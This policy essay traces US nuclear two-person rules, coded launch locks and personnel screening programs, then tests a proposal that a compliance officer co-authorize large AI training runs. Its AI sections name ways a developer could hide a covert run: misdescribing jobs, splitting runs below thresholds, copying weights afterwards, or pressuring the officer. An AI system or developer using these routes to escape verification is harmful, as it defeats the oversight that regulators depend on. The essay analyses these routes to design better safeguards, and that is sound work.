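# Two-person rules and personnel reliability programs in nuclear custody, and their use for large AI training runs

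## Nuclear custody, trusted insiders and the question for AI training

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people, each able to spot a wrong act by the other, to be present for or take part in a sensitive action. A personnel reliability program selects and certifies people for sensitive work, then continues to monitor them once they have the job. The United States uses both in the custody of its nuclear weapons to guard against insiders, people with authorized access who could misuse it. One proposal for AI governance borrows the two-person idea. A developer could start a very large training job only after a compliance officer had approved it, so training a powerful model in secret would require a second person's help.

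### Why nuclear forces worry about insiders

A nuclear weapon must work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. These demands conflict, because much of what makes a weapon harder to misuse also makes it slower or less certain to use. Engineers at Sandia Corporation, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, conceded in *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) that the easy way to gain safety is to give up some readiness, though they thought careful design could sometimes avoid the loss.

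In practice, readiness has sometimes taken priority over safety. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a safety engineer's history of the laboratory's work, describes a bomb with two separate features to prevent accidental detonation. The aging F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe lacked the equipment to send one of those features its signal in flight. The Air Force bypassed that feature on the ground, over Stevens's objection, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with only one of their two protections.

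The Sandia engineers sorted the hazards into four groups: equipment that malfunctions by itself, equipment that malfunctions because of fire, shock or stray signals, human error, and deliberate unauthorized acts. For accidents, the government could specify a probability of nuclear detonation, which Stevens gives as one in a million per exposure. Stevens thought no meaningful probability could be given for deliberate misuse, since the risk depends on who is trying and how. Engineers can burn or crush components and count the failures, but they can't test for deliberate misuse in the same way.

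Treason is only one possible cause. The engineers' list included enemy sabotage, a psychotic act, and the seizure of weapons stationed with allied forces. It also included a crew firing because of faulty local intelligence or because it misread a nearby nuclear accident, which even an entirely loyal crew might do.

Fences and locks do less against insiders than against strangers, because insiders are already past the fence and often know how the lock works. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, recounts an example from Stevens's history. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and set off a powered flight. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. The Sandia engineers also recommended cutting back the training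 manuals, which were detailed enough to help an unauthorized user detonate a weapon.

They also described an ideal weapon that would defeat a person with unlimited information, equipment and skill who lacked only the right code. They judged it probably unattainable. They considered it feasible to build a weapon that took so long to break into that there would be time for corrective action, though the delay helps only if somebody else is around to notice.

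### A second person and screened people

One way to guard against a trusted insider is a two-person rule, which prevents anyone from acting alone. The historian Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the US Air Force's stated aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. Sometimes engineers build the rule into the equipment. A Titan II missile would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both.

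The other safeguard is to select carefully who gets near a weapon. The Defense Department does this through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and the Energy Department, which builds the weapons, has a counterpart called the Human Reliability Program (HRP). The PRP's stated purpose, in the 1993 Defense Department directive, is to ensure "the highest possible standards of individual reliability" among people with nuclear weapon duties.

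The two-person rule and personnel screening are each meant to cover the other's weakness. A second person is useful only if that person recognizes a wrong act and objects to it. Two insiders who collude, meaning they knowingly work together to break a rule, can outwardly comply with the two-person rule while defeating its purpose. Screening is meant to make a willing partner hard to find. The second person is a safeguard in case screening fails, since screeners make mistakes and a person who was steady at certification may not be steady three years later.

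The argument assumes that the two people do not fail for the same reason. If both obey a commander who has gone wrong, or both believe the same false report, the second person adds little protection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

### How the rules arose

In the late 1940s, nobody needed a two-person rule to prevent a peacetime nuclear detonation, because custodians kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and crews spent many hours preparing a weapon for use. Stevens calls this protection "absolute, not probabilistic" against everything except deliberate human action. Even a deliberate detonation would in effect have required two institutions to take part, since the military would first have had to get the nuclear material from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose agent held it.

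That arrangement ended in the mid-1950s, when designers moved to sealed-pit weapons. These use nuclear material more efficiently, but the material is permanently installed inside the high explosive. Around the same time, better Soviet delivery systems reduced the warning the United States could expect of an attack, and the military began keeping a large part of the stockpile ready for use within minutes. More people now worked near complete weapons, many of which were overseas.

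Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, then an Air Force think tank, studied the danger. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), a blog post, reproduces his later recollection that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. Iklé recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the weapons get coded locks. Wellerstein's *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* (2018) dates the RAND memorandum to October 15, 1958. Iklé also remembered General Curtis LeMay ordering every recommendation into effect, but the history of the coded locks is more complicated than that.

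The dates fit reasonably well for the two-person rule. The reference article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the rule to the late 1950s. In June 1960 a Defense Department directive required "positive measures" against any deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without proper orders. The Sandia engineers defined the "two-man rule" in October 1961 as "no single individual allowed access to a weapon". The National Security Archive reads them as recommending that the rule be introduced, but they list it among procedures already effective "throughout weapon life", so it was probably in use by then.

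They listed the rule under accidental human actions. For deliberate acts, they wrote that the precautions were basically the same but not necessarily as effective, since the person involved wants the weapon to go off. So in an early official account of the rule, they already doubted how well it would work against deliberate acts, the use for which it later became famous.

The next development was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Stevens traces it to a switch that Sandia had developed by 1960 for electrical safety. He was not involved himself and relied on documents and on people who were. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard a briefing on the switch, then joined a congressional committee's trip in December 1960 as its scientific adviser. The committee was worried about custody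 of the weapons, and Agnew saw that a coded switch could help.

Several high-level studies followed, and some concluded that security measures alone were enough. The military services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link (PAL). On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy signed an order to put the devices in all American nuclear weapon systems deployed in support of NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission received $23 million for the work. Stevens remembers resentment among officers that lasted for years. The order did not cover weapons outside NATO roles, so the statement in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* that most weapons received PALs in 1962 looks too strong.

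A lock of this kind can stand in for a second person. The Sandia engineers suggested that where one man operated a weapon system alone, a coded control might restore the intent of the two-man concept, because whoever held the code would have to agree. The lock also helps if an allied government decides to seize the weapons on its soil. Two of that government's own soldiers would be no better a safeguard than one, but it would still lack a code held in another country's chain of command.

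The PRP is also a Cold War program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel-Reliability Program. Directive* replaced one dated April 23, 1981, according to its record, and the 1993 version canceled one from December 1985. The mandatory procedures are now in a manual, the department's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which was amended in 2022. The concern behind such programs was already present in 1961, when the Sandia engineers called human behavior "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety".

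### Why a limit on AI training would need verification

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A large training run is one that uses more computation than a threshold set by a law, policy or agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the largest runs of its time as occupying hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Runs of that size leave a physical and logistical footprint, and most are carried out by large organizations.

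Observers can see a data center without knowing what its owner is doing inside. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Similarly, the same types of uranium centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. This is why countries that renounce nuclear weapons also accept inspectors.

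If several countries, or one government and the companies under it, agree to limit large training runs, law-abiding developers will comply. Others may not, particularly if they expect nobody to notice. If no one can check compliance, a party that keeps the agreement has little assurance that the others do. Shavit adds a more benign case, in which rivals would all prefer to spend more time on testing, but each feels pressure to cut corners because none can tell whether the others are taking that time.

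A covert training run is a large training run hidden from the body entitled to know about it. Shavit borrows a term from cryptography and calls the developer behind such a run a "covert adversary", meaning one that may gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. A high enough chance of exposure can deter such a developer.

Shavit proposes that chips log traces of their activity and that inspectors later check a sample of the chips for signs of a forbidden run in the preceding months. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 could not all be found or refitted, so a small enough run could go unnoticed on them. Once a run has finished, its owner can also copy the resulting weights without anyone detecting it, and the copies work on much more ordinary hardware. Discovering the violation afterwards does not undo it, which is a reason to want a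 check before training starts.

### The claim that a covert run needs an accomplice

The check borrowed from nuclear custody is a person, in this case a compliance officer placed in or assigned to an AI developer to verify that it follows the rules. Under co-authorization, an action cannot start until a second, designated person has approved it. If that person is the compliance officer, no large training run can begin without the officer's approval. A developer that wants to hide a run from the authorities must then win over the officer whose job is to prevent it.

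If that is right, it matters a good deal to a developer that cheats only when it expects to look innocent, because even approaching the officer risks being reported. But the claim depends on the answers to three questions.

A two-person rule works only if the action can't happen without both people, as when a missile can't be launched without two keys. An officer's signature on a form doesn't prevent a training run if the engineers can start the computers without it. The approval also has to be for the job that actually runs. Since harmful and harmless training look much alike from outside, a developer might deceive the officer without needing an accomplice, by describing a run falsely or dividing it into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

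The second person may not be independent. The nuclear rule is aimed mainly at an individual who acts against the wishes of an organization that wants the rule kept, but a covert training run might well be the organization's own project. If the company's leaders order the run and also decide the officer's pay and prospects, the officer and the engineers are under the same pressure, and their two approvals may give no more protection than one. This danger is closer to the allied government seizing weapons on its soil than to the lone airman, and the United States used a code held by someone else to guard against such a seizure.

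An independent officer may still approve a training run they should refuse, out of habit, friendship, fear or trust in a colleague's explanation. An officer who does refuse also needs to report the refusal to the outside body entitled to know. Otherwise, the company's managers can look for a more compliant officer or a way around the approval, and that body will not have been told of the refusal.

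## What the nuclear two-person rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) states the two-person rule in three sentences. The rule covers any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each military service turns it into more detailed instructions. The Air Force has published several of these, so its version, the Two-Person Concept, is a good one to examine closely.

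### The Air Force's version

From 2013 to March 2020, the main text was U.S. Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The Air Force then merged it with four other instructions into the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in April 2022. The merged instruction was apparently still in force in March 2024, when the Air Force updated a supplement to it for units in Europe and Africa, also called *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023). *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a broader policy that the Air Force reissued in January 2026, does not replace the merged instruction.

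The Air Force kept most of the rule after the merger but changed its stated aim. The earlier aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" act wrongly on a weapon. Since 2020, the aim has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for doing so. The new wording is more modest and probably more accurate, because a second person can always fail to notice something.

The rule applies in no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Units mark the zones at the entry points inside a facility but put up no signs outside, presumably so that a stranger can't tell which building or aircraft matters. To count as one of the two people, someone must meet five conditions:

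- certification under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP);
- knowledge of the safety and security requirements of the task;
- the ability to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act promptly;
- completed training in nuclear surety, the Air Force's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons;
- assignment to that particular task.

The 2020 text adds that the commander must authorize each member of the pair and a supervisor must verify that they qualify.

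The third condition is the hardest to meet. A guard who watches a technician open a panel without knowing what the technician should be doing behind it doesn't count as a second person, however alert the guard is. A compliance officer at an AI developer could easily be in the same position, lacking the expertise to spot a falsely described training job.

Team members must also maintain two-person control until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. If they see an incorrect procedure or an unauthorized act, they must take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop it, and they must report deviations at once to the appropriate supervisor. The duty to intervene has no exception for rank, so on paper an airman must stop a colonel. The 2013 instruction made failure to carry out these duties an offense under Article 92 of the military's criminal code.

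The report goes to a supervisor in the same organization, so reporting would be little use to a compliance officer whose managers had ordered a covert training run.

### Opportunity counts as a violation

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, its delivery system or a critical component (a part the Air Force has singled out for special protection). A technician who spends two minutes alone beside an open missile has been part of a violation, even if the technician touches nothing and intends no harm. Anyone who detects a violation must report it.

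This standard is sensible because skilled tampering may leave no visible trace. An investigator can fairly easily establish who was in a room and for how long, but may never learn what somebody did to a circuit. Under this standard, a count of violations measures how often the protection lapsed and is only weak evidence of how often anyone tried to misuse a weapon.

Losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague had no chance to do anything wrong. When more than two people maintain control, one of them may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why. One team member may also go briefly out of sight for a specific task when constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible.

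The Air Force allows departures from the rule when a weapon's own safety rules authorize them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. Even in an emergency, the Defense Department's general rules forbid anyone to expend a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The third departure, which the Air Force has added since 2013, covers maintenance at a missile launch center. One qualified person may watch a particular door alone after the crew has removed all critical components from the center. In place of the second person, the Air Force requires two combination locks on the entrance, and no individual may know both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance team must also put a numbered seal on the door and check the number with an off-site record keeper, both when they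 apply the seal and when they break it. The team gets its seals daily and may not keep spares on site. If the person at the door knows neither combination, the maintenance team splits the two among its members.

The two-person rule is harder to apply to single-seat fighters, which have no room for a second person. The Air Force bars only pilots with interim certification, whose screening is not yet complete, from flying one loaded with nuclear weapons. A fully certified pilot may therefore be alone with a weapon, and security then depends on screening and on whatever coded locks the weapon carries.

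### Keeping the pair independent

Two provisions in both the 2013 and the 2020 texts protect the independence of the second person.

The first concerns entry controllers, who decide who may enter a no-lone zone. They are subject to the two-person rule themselves, and they may not form a team with anyone inside the zone. Otherwise, a short-staffed unit could count the controller as the second person for a technician working inside, even though the controller would be busy at the door and might not see the work. The separation also means that a technician who corrupts the controller can get in but still has no partner inside.

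The other provision forbids pairing two people who both hold interim certification. Someone whose screening is incomplete may work with a fully certified colleague, but if neither person's screening were complete, the same missing check could leave a problem in both undetected, a form of common-mode failure.

The Air Force has since added exclusions based on what people know. Anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, the Energy Department's category for weaknesses that could allow deliberate unauthorized use of a weapon, may not serve on a two-person team that could give access to a nuclear weapon. Nor may anyone whose personnel file carries a restriction code that the Air Force explains in its instruction on unauthorized-launch studies. These people may be loyal, but someone who has studied how to defeat the safeguards would need less help than an ordinary technician and might be able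 to do something that the other team member wouldn't recognize.

Routine work has similar separations. The people who store and account for tamper seals must not also be responsible for installing them. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require a "last-look inspection" of the test silo before certain electronic launch tests. The two-person inspection team must not include anyone who prepared the silo, since people checking their own work tend to see what they meant to do and miss their mistakes.

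At allied bases, foreign nationals can join a two-person team if the host nation screens them under an equivalent program. In some cases, the host nation's pilot is the only person with authority to vouch for access. An American custodian must then stay in the exclusion area until an authorized release of the weapon. Like the coded locks, the custodian is a check on the allied government.

Storage depends less on people watching each other. A unit can keep critical components in a vault inside a no-lone zone, with every entrance secured by either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a continuously staffed location elsewhere. The Energy Department's two-person rule also uses dual locks, so an employee with one key or combination needs a colleague to get in. These locks prevent a lone person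 from entering, whereas a seal can only show afterwards that somebody did. Once two people are inside, however, protection again depends on one of them noticing what the other is doing.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Missile launch is the most familiar use of the two-person rule, and the one where engineers have built most of the rule into equipment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a preserved launch control center for the Minuteman missile. An alarm sounds in the underground center and a coded message comes over the loudspeakers. The two officers on duty, a commander and a deputy, must first authenticate the message by comparing its code with one in a sealed authenticator. Under the current safety rules, both officers must authenticate the order before starting any command to enable or launch a missile. One officer at a time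 may sleep on shift, but not while the authenticators' container is unlocked.

The officers then opened a small red safe above the deputy's panel, which had a lock for each officer so that neither could open it alone. Each took one of the two launch keys inside to a separate console. The commander read the codes aloud, the deputy repeated each character, and they turned their keys in unison. As on the Titan II, the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both; at Delta One, the distance was 12 feet. According to *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer, the crew of today's Minuteman III must turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which takes all four of their hands.

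A missile will not respond to this unless the crew has first enabled it with a code. An officer who manages the codes told Wiese that enabling a missile is like cocking a single-action pistol before pulling the trigger. The codes come from the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, outside the launch crew's unit, so that two officers who conspire would lack something they need. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that crews before 1977 already had the code, which would have defeated this safeguard. The Air Force denies it. The present rules also forbid any individual, courier team or installation team from holding at one time a combination of codes or devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

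A successful key turn counts as only one launch vote. The officer Wiese interviewed said, "One crew can't launch by themselves." In the older Minuteman II system, another launch center or an airborne command post had to concur, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

The safety rules suggest, however, that one launch center's vote can eventually take effect if no other center blocks it. They set a minimum of 30 minutes on the "one-vote timer" to give other centers time to recognize and inhibit a single launch command, and the timer would be unnecessary if one vote could never take effect. The likely reason is that an enemy attack might leave only one center working, and the United States wants that center to be able to carry out an authorized launch. If so, protection against a rogue crew depends partly on a second crew's consent and partly on a second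 crew's veto, which requires somebody to be watching and able to act within half an hour.

The Air Force requires that, in normal operation, at least two launch centers in a squadron be able to monitor and inhibit every operational missile. If a center could launch a missile that no other center could monitor and inhibit, maintenance crews must make the missile safe by hand. When only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must normally clear the launch codes from its equipment, keeping only the code for blocking a launch, and both officers must stay awake. The emergency procedure for using launch codes in a lone center is to bring in a second crew. Four officers are then on duty there, and both crews must authenticate an order before starting a launch.

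A lone center does not have to clear its launch codes during an advanced state of readiness, but it must begin the four-officer procedure as soon as the situation permits. Two officers might therefore temporarily have launch codes with no second center able to intervene, in a crisis when orders are most likely to be confused. The exception exists because of the long-standing conflict between keeping weapons ready and keeping them safe.

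The system also guards against a crew that refuses to launch. Several centers acting together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, so no single crew can start or prevent a nuclear war.

The nuclear two-person rule requires much more than two people in the room. The equipment won't accept a command from one officer alone, the second vote comes from people at another site, and a code comes from a different organization.

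### Authentic orders and wise ones

All of these checks test whether an order is genuine. The crew's checking is complete once the code in the message matches the code in the authenticator. Neither officer has to agree that the launch is wise, and the procedure gives them no information to judge that.

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering asked about this gap while training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He wanted to know how he could tell that a launch order had come "from a sane president." Hering had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War and told Radiolab (2017) that he had an outstanding record. The Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs, and he chose missile duty to stay on the front line.

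The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he did not get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the service moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that an officer carrying out a launch order has no need to know whether it is lawful. Hering replied that, as a human being, he did need to know. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) presents him as a man who sacrificed his career for integrity.

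General Russell Dougherty later gave a less flattering account, saying that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the keys. Hering denied this and said he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience. If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a practical reason to remove Hering, because a deterrent force can't depend on each officer's private opinion of the president. Hering's question remains unanswered under either account.

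The case also shows what the Air Force wants from the second person. Wiese writes that the PRP weeds out people who might launch without orders and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Both officers in a launch center have passed this screening. They are a reasonable check on each other, but hardly one on a president who gives a terrible order through the proper channels, because the Air Force chose them partly for their willingness to obey authentic orders.

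The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that the president may ask for military advice but does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a launch, and neither can overrule the order. The president proves his identity to Pentagon officials with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card he carries. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

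The legal basis for the president's authority to order nuclear use is less settled than the practice. The Congressional Research Service derives the authority from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first codified in a 1948 paper that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required."

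One possible check on a launch order is military officers' duty to obey only lawful orders. An attack might break the laws of armed conflict if it were unnecessary, disproportionate or indiscriminate. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. That could matter when senior commanders have time to talk to the president, but it would matter much less in a launch center. Bruce Blair, who served in one from 1972 to 1974, said in Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018) that there was "really no latitude to question an order", and he was not reassured by the idea that disobedience might be the main safeguard.

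The usual defense of sole authority is speed. Russian land-based missiles could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide; Blair put it at about six. If a second official had to consent and could not be found, an attack might destroy the command system before the United States could respond. Another reason, according to Blair, is that civilian leaders after the Second World War worried that the military might use nuclear weapons without proper authority, and didn't want it to make the decision.

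These arguments are good when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker when the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, because then there may be hours or days to consult someone. Most of the serious reform proposals concern first use. A bill reintroduced in 2023 would require Congress to declare war before a nuclear first strike. Another proposal, which Blair described with little hope that Congress would adopt it, would put the secretary of defense and the attorney general in the chain of command for first use. The attorney general would have to certify that the order complied with the laws of war and that no alternative would eliminate the threat.

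That proposal is closer to co-authorization of AI training than anything launch crews do now, because the attorney general would judge the order itself and could withhold consent from the president. A compliance officer would need the same kind of authority to stop a covert run ordered by a company's chief executive. The United States has never given that authority to a second person in its nuclear chain of command.

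## How nuclear staff are screened, and what the program's records show

The technician who services a missile must pass the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), just as the launch officers do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) sets the program's policy, and the 2015 manual gives the detailed procedures. In July 2026, the manual was still on the official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, published by the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. The Air Force adds its own requirements in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

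### Which jobs need certification

The Department of Defense sorts nuclear jobs mainly by access and technical knowledge. Access is the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical component, or the codes and devices that control the weapon's use. A visitor does not have access if a certified escort is watching and could detect an unauthorized act. Technical knowledge means knowing how to carry out a deliberate act that could arm, launch, disable or detonate a weapon and that normal monitoring might miss.

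People with both access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them hold critical positions. They include missile crews, bomber crews, maintenance technicians and anyone who distributes sealed authenticators. Crane operators and drivers who handle weapons without knowing how they work hold controlled positions, as do the guards who decide who gets in, even if they never touch a weapon. Clerks and cooks need no certification. By the same test, an AI developer's critical positions would include the engineers who could start a large training run and disguise it in the logs.

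### One technician's path through the program

Suppose the Air Force assigns a technician to maintain Minuteman missiles. She will have access and technical knowledge, so the position is critical.

Screening begins before a service member moves to a nuclear unit. Within 60 days of the assignment notice, a central personnel office or her current commander reviews her records and decides whether she seems to qualify. The commander of her new unit then becomes her certifying official, who judges whether she is reliable enough for the work.

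A person in a critical position must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, whereas a controlled position requires only Secret. The Defense Department calls for a new investigation every five years. The Department of the Air Force enrolls its people in continuous vetting and collects an updated security questionnaire every five years. If a candidate's investigation is unfinished but she already holds a suitable clearance, the commander can grant interim certification, which limits whom she may work with.

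A clinician trained in the program reads a candidate's medical, mental health and dental records. The clinician has to evaluate her in person only if the records are inadequate, and adds a mental health consultation only if something suggests one is needed. A candidate with a complete and unremarkable file might therefore pass without an examination. The clinician reports the medical facts he or she considers relevant to the commander, who decides whether the candidate passes.

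The commander reads her personnel file and any other information the base has about her conduct, then interviews her personally. The interview can't be part of a routine orientation briefing, but the commander still spends much of it explaining why the job matters, what the standards are, and what she must report about herself and others.

The Air Force requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after a person's first certification, so someone newly certified could work on missiles for about six weeks before taking it. After that, military members of the program take at least one test each calendar year.

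The Department of Defense asks for "an overall common sense judgment" of each candidate, with no score or pass mark. It lists nine kinds of concern, each with circumstances that might excuse it. Unpaid debts, for instance, count against a candidate, but less so if they followed a medical emergency and the candidate is repaying them. Having ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks automatically excludes a candidate, but marijuana use before joining the service does not.

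After certifying a staff member, the program evaluates her continuously for as long as she has the job. The commander must observe her frequently and consider her conduct both on and off duty. She agrees to let the program check her police, credit and employment records. She must disclose anything that could affect her reliability, including a telehealth appointment with a civilian doctor, and must tell clinics about her status in the personnel reliability program before they treat her. If she spends more than 60 days on leave or travel where nobody can evaluate her, the unit screens her records again and the commander interviews her when she returns.

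Staff in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) must also watch their colleagues in the program. If one appears to be involved in something that could affect their reliability, staff must tell a supervisor, the unit's PRP monitor or the commander. Failing to report it "may cast doubt on the individual's own reliability", in the Air Force's words, and can lead to administrative action.

Suppose the police arrest her for drunk driving. The commander must at least suspend her, which removes her from nuclear duties without starting decertification. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it to a year. If the clinician finds no disorder and the arrest looks like an isolated incident, she may return to work. Decertification is mandatory if she is diagnosed with alcohol use disorder and drops out of treatment, or if the commander loses confidence in her reliability.

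A commander who decertifies someone has 15 workdays to give that person the reasons in writing. A reviewing official higher in the chain of command examines every decertification, may ask for more information, and has another 15 workdays to respond. If the official approves, the decision becomes part of the person's permanent record. The person can present evidence to Air Force headquarters and ask it to reconsider. Someone who lost certification because of alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare and get a favorable psychological evaluation.

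### The Energy Department's program and others

The Energy Department runs its Human Reliability Program (HRP) under Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with large quantities of weapons-usable material. Like the PRP, it includes a security review, drug tests and a duty to report, but it is more clinical. Employees must recertify every year and see a psychologist each time. They also take a written psychological test at the start and every third year, as well as random alcohol tests. Someone who loses certification can request a hearing before an office outside their management.

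Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, urged the Defense Department to require a physician's examination of every candidate, an interview to assess emotional stability, and standardized psychological tests. The department still does not require the tests or an examination of every candidate. When Abrams wrote, France was already giving nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examining them twice a year, while Britain screened them only with its ordinary checks on fitness for military service.

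### The decertification figures

Abrams also published the Defense Department's yearly totals for the PRP from 1975 to 1990. A selection shows the trend.

| Year | People in the program | Decertifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
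| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank by 44 percent, probably because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automated surveillance. Decertifications fell faster, by 63 percent.

The 16 yearly figures add up to 66,133 decertifications, and so do the figures for the separate causes. Abrams prints a total of 66,503, which looks like a misprint. The difference of 370 is too small to affect any conclusion.

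Drug abuse was the most common cause, with 19,863 cases, or 30 percent. Another 20 percent involved mental, physical or character traits that the military thought would make someone unreliable. Courts-martial, serious civil convictions and contempt for authority accounted for 16 percent, poor attitude or motivation for 15 percent, alcohol abuse for about 10 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. The timing fits only loosely, since the rate stayed near 5 percent through 1983 and then dropped by a quarter in one year. A delay is plausible, because testing may catch more users at first and deter them later. The rate would have dropped in the same way if commanders had become less vigilant. Abrams saw no evidence of that, but the totals alone cannot rule it out.

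These figures describe the Cold War program. The Department of Defense still requires each service to report its certifications and decertifications every February, but a current total would be hard to compare with the 1990 total. The Air Force, for example, now screens its security forces under a separate program with the same essential elements. The department's recommended form also has no line for suspensions or for candidates whom commanders rejected before certification, so even complete recent reports on that form would not show how many unsuitable people the first screening keeps out.

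### How many unreliable people remain

Abrams infers from the 1990 figures that the nuclear forces contained on average "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" at any one time. This doesn't follow, because the 1,900 are the people the program removed, and the number it missed depends on how well it detects unstable people.

An excellent program and a poor one could have the same decertification rate. Suppose a program catches a fraction *d* of the unreliable people in a given year and never removes a reliable one. If it removes *R* people, it misses *R*(1 − *d*)/*d*. When *R* is 1,900, a program that catches 90 percent misses about 210 people, one that catches half misses 1,900, and one that catches 20 percent misses 7,600. Under these assumptions, Abrams's number is right only if the program catches exactly half.

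A more charitable reading is that Abrams was counting unreliable people who worked near weapons before the program caught them. The average number present at any moment equals the yearly removals multiplied by the average time, in years, between becoming unreliable and leaving. That gives 1,900 people if the delay was a year and 475 if it was three months. Abrams gives no figure for the delay, so "at least" is unsupported on this reading too.

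"Unstable" is also too strong a word for many of the people in the count. The count includes soldiers who had a poor attitude or had neglected their duties. By Abrams's figures, psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for only 27 percent of the 1990 decertifications, or about 510 people.

Abrams was still probably right that the PRP missed a good many people, at least around 1980. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of military respondents said they had used drugs in the past month. People certified under the program presumably used drugs less than other service members, since they had more to lose. But even at a quarter of the general rate, nearly 7 percent of them would have been recent users, while the program removed 4.7 percent of its members that year for all causes combined.

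The same comparison proves little for later years. By 1988, only 9 percent of military personnel reported using any drugs in the past year. A quarter of that is 2.25 percent, which is lower than that year's decertification rate of 2.8 percent.

### The Bangor cases

The cases at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State help explain how the program can miss someone, which a count of removals can't show. About 5,000 servicemen worked there, and 1,024 of them held PRP certification. They were responsible for 1,700 nuclear weapons, most of them aboard Trident submarines.

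In January 1989, Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself while on duty in a guard tower. For several weeks he had talked about killing himself, injured his own arms and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Nobody reported any of this before his death. According to Abrams, Jelly would have lost his certification if someone had.

That July, Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the submarine *Alaska*, murdered an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement. In August, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. Pawlyk had served for five years on a nuclear submarine and had held a command at Bangor, but by then he led a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon.

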